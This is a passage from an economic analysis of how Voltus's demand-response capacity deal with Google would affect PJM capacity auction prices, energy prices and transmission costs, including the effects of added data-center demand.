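2. At exactly 100%, the price is $444.
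3. Another 1,070 megawatts lower it by $82, to $362.
4. The cost of the auction falls from $23.5 billion to $19.3 billion, a saving of $4.2 billion a year.

The saving is over 30 times what the gigawatt would earn at the July price, because every seller receives the same price. A household with a 3-kilowatt peak would save about $7 a month if its supplier bought everything at auction. Many suppliers don't, so the actual savings would be smaller and some would arrive later.

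This estimate assumes that no other seller drops out when the price falls. The re-run gives this some support, since raising the price from $325 to $555 brought in only 77 more megawatts. But sellers might offer differently without a cap, and PJM's *2028/2029 BRA Supply Curves* (2026) shows only a smoothed graph of their offers. If half a megawatt dropped out for every megawatt Voltus added, the saving would be about $2.1 billion.

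The table compares the main cases, assuming nobody drops out.

| Market before the extra 1,070 MW | Price before | Price after | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July auction, with the cap | $325 | $325 | +$127 million |
| PJM's re-run, without the cap | $555 | $555 | +$217 million |
| No cap, supply equal to the requirement | $444 | $362 | −$4.2 billion |
| No cap, supply 2% above the requirement | $247 | $201 | −$2.4 billion |

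Most of the savings in the last two rows are revenue that power plant owners would lose. Customers benefit in the short run, but lower prices give owners less reason to build new plants or keep old ones open. Over several years, some of the supply would probably disappear and the price would rise again.

### How long the cap lasts

The cap covers auctions for delivery years up to 2029/30, which ends in May 2030. NRG (2026), a power supplier, listed the 2029/30 auction for 9 December 2026 and expected the 2030/31 auction, the first to use the ordinary curve again, in May 2027.

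Google's commitment runs through 2040, so most of it falls after the cap is due to end. But PJM has already extended the cap once, with support from the White House and all 13 governors in the region. Politicians who backed a limit of $325 may not want to let the price rise to $555 a few years later. Utility Dive reported that Jefferies analysts expect changes that lower capacity prices. A redesigned auction could make the estimates above irrelevant.

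Before 2030, customers are more likely to save through the emergency purchase. In July, PJM (2026) planned to reduce that purchase by the amount of any documented private contracts. If all 1,070 megawatts qualified and were ready in time, which is unlikely, they could replace up to $217 million a year of purchases at the price limit of $555 per megawatt-day.

### If the gigawatt brings a gigawatt of demand

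The estimates so far include the supply Voltus adds but hold demand constant. Google is paying for this capacity because it is building data centers, which add demand. At PJM's usual ratio, 1,070 megawatts of accredited capacity can cover data centers with a peak demand of about 1,138 megawatts.

Take the same uncapped market, with supply equal to the requirement before Google adds anything:

| What Google adds | Auction price |
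|---|---|
| Nothing | $444 |
| Data centers without new capacity | $525 |
| Data centers and matching capacity | $444 |

If the data centers would be built even without the deal, the deal lowers the capacity price from $525 to $444 and saves other customers about $4 billion a year. If Google can build them only because it has this capacity, the price is $444 with or without the deal, and other customers save nothing. Their capacity costs don't rise either, provided the data centers pay their own share.

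While the price is at the cap, the same difference affects reliability. The new capacity reduces the shortage by 1,070 megawatts if it serves data centers that were already coming, but leaves it unchanged if it brings an equal amount of new demand.

A deal can first offset the demand it brings forward and later save other electricity customers money. Suppose a utility would have connected a Google data center in 2033 but agrees to do it in 2031 because of Voltus's capacity. For two years, that capacity only offsets demand that the deal brought forward. From 2033, when the data center would have been connected anyway, the capacity starts to save other customers money. The saving lasts as long as Voltus keeps its own customers.

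Google's interest in speed suggests that the deal will bring some demand forward. But PJM's forecast may already include some of the data centers. If so, their demand is already part of PJM's capacity requirement, and Voltus's capacity would help offset it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each effect to expect without knowing which sites the capacity is for.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel gave another reason to doubt that all the demand would come without the agreement. Exelon, whose utilities include Commonwealth Edison, had cut its "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts to 11 in about half a year. The Office also said local approvals were getting harder to obtain. If a local government approves a Google data center partly because of the Voltus agreement, the agreement has helped create the demand it offsets.

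If the deal lets a data center open earlier, it also creates more risk for other customers when the capacity isn't new. A factory that switches to Voltus from another aggregator adds nothing to supply, so a data center that opens early because of that factory's pledge pushes the price toward $525. If the data center would have opened then anyway, paying for the factory's pledge wastes Google's money but doesn't make other customers worse off.

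### What Google pays

Data centers with a peak demand of 1,138 megawatts would use about 10 million megawatt-hours a year if they ran at full power the whole time. That energy would cost about $506 million at PJM's average price for 2025. Capacity bought through Google's normal utility rates would add about $127 million at the July price. If Google pays Voltus a similar amount and gets no credit from its utilities, the deal raises its combined energy and capacity costs by about a fifth.

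Google would get little of that back through lower capacity prices. In the uncapped example, its data centers make up less than 1% of the capacity requirement. If the deal lowers the price by $81, Google saves about $32 million a year and other customers, including its competitors, get almost all of the remaining $4 billion. This supports Google's claim that the deal can benefit the wider grid, but it also makes lower prices an unlikely reason for Google to sign it.

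### Energy prices

The deal does very little to meet data centers' energy use, which continues at all hours. If it brings forward 1,138 megawatts of steady demand, PJM's average demand would rise by about 1.2%, and more expensive plants would have to run more often. An energy price increase of 16 cents per megawatt-hour, or 0.3% of the 2025 average of $50.73, would cost PJM's customers about $127 million a year, as much as the gigawatt would earn at the July auction price.

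Voltus's customers can lower energy prices by using less power during a shortage, when demand is highest and each megawatt saved may keep an expensive plant off. But they are also paid for the energy they save. If PJM called on the whole project for 36 hours in a year, as it did with customers around Baltimore in 2025, and paid $1,100 per megawatt-hour, the payments would total about $47 million. Companies that buy power in the real-time market would cover most of that and could pass the cost on to their customers.

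### Transmission costs

A new data center may need its own grid connection as well as stronger lines and substations elsewhere. These wider upgrades serve many customers, so other customers can end up paying for part of them. Bowring told Utility Dive that customers in PJM are already paying higher transmission and energy costs because of data centers.

FERC's June order did not address how PJM divides these costs, and ratepayer advocates complained about that on 17 July, Howland reported. Connecting data centers faster could make the problem worse if the rules for sharing costs stay the same. In October, the Department of Energy similarly urged PJM to make large new users pay for both the generation and the infrastructure that serve them.

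Data centers could also lower other customers' bills, because they pay transmission charges, which spreads the cost of existing lines over more electricity. Google's figure of $100 billion in national savings relies on the same idea. Other customers save money if data centers pay more in these charges than their new lines cost, and pay more if the charges fall short. The capacity agreement does not change how those payments compare with the cost of the lines.

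The deal also cannot replace transmission lines. PJM found that neither Dominion's zone in Virginia nor the area around Baltimore and Washington could import as much power as it might need in an emergency. Delays to important upgrades, most of them in Dominion's zone, were a major cause. If a factory in Ohio cuts its use, the lines into Virginia still can't carry more power, so Virginia would still need the upgrades, and its customers could still share the cost.

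In March, Google joined a White House pledge meant to protect consumers from price increases like these. Bowring considers the pledge impossible to keep under PJM's current rules unless data centers buy their capacity in a separate auction. That auction would not determine who pays for transmission. To keep that part of the pledge, Google would need to pay for the transmission upgrades its data centers require, and neither company has said the agreement covers them.
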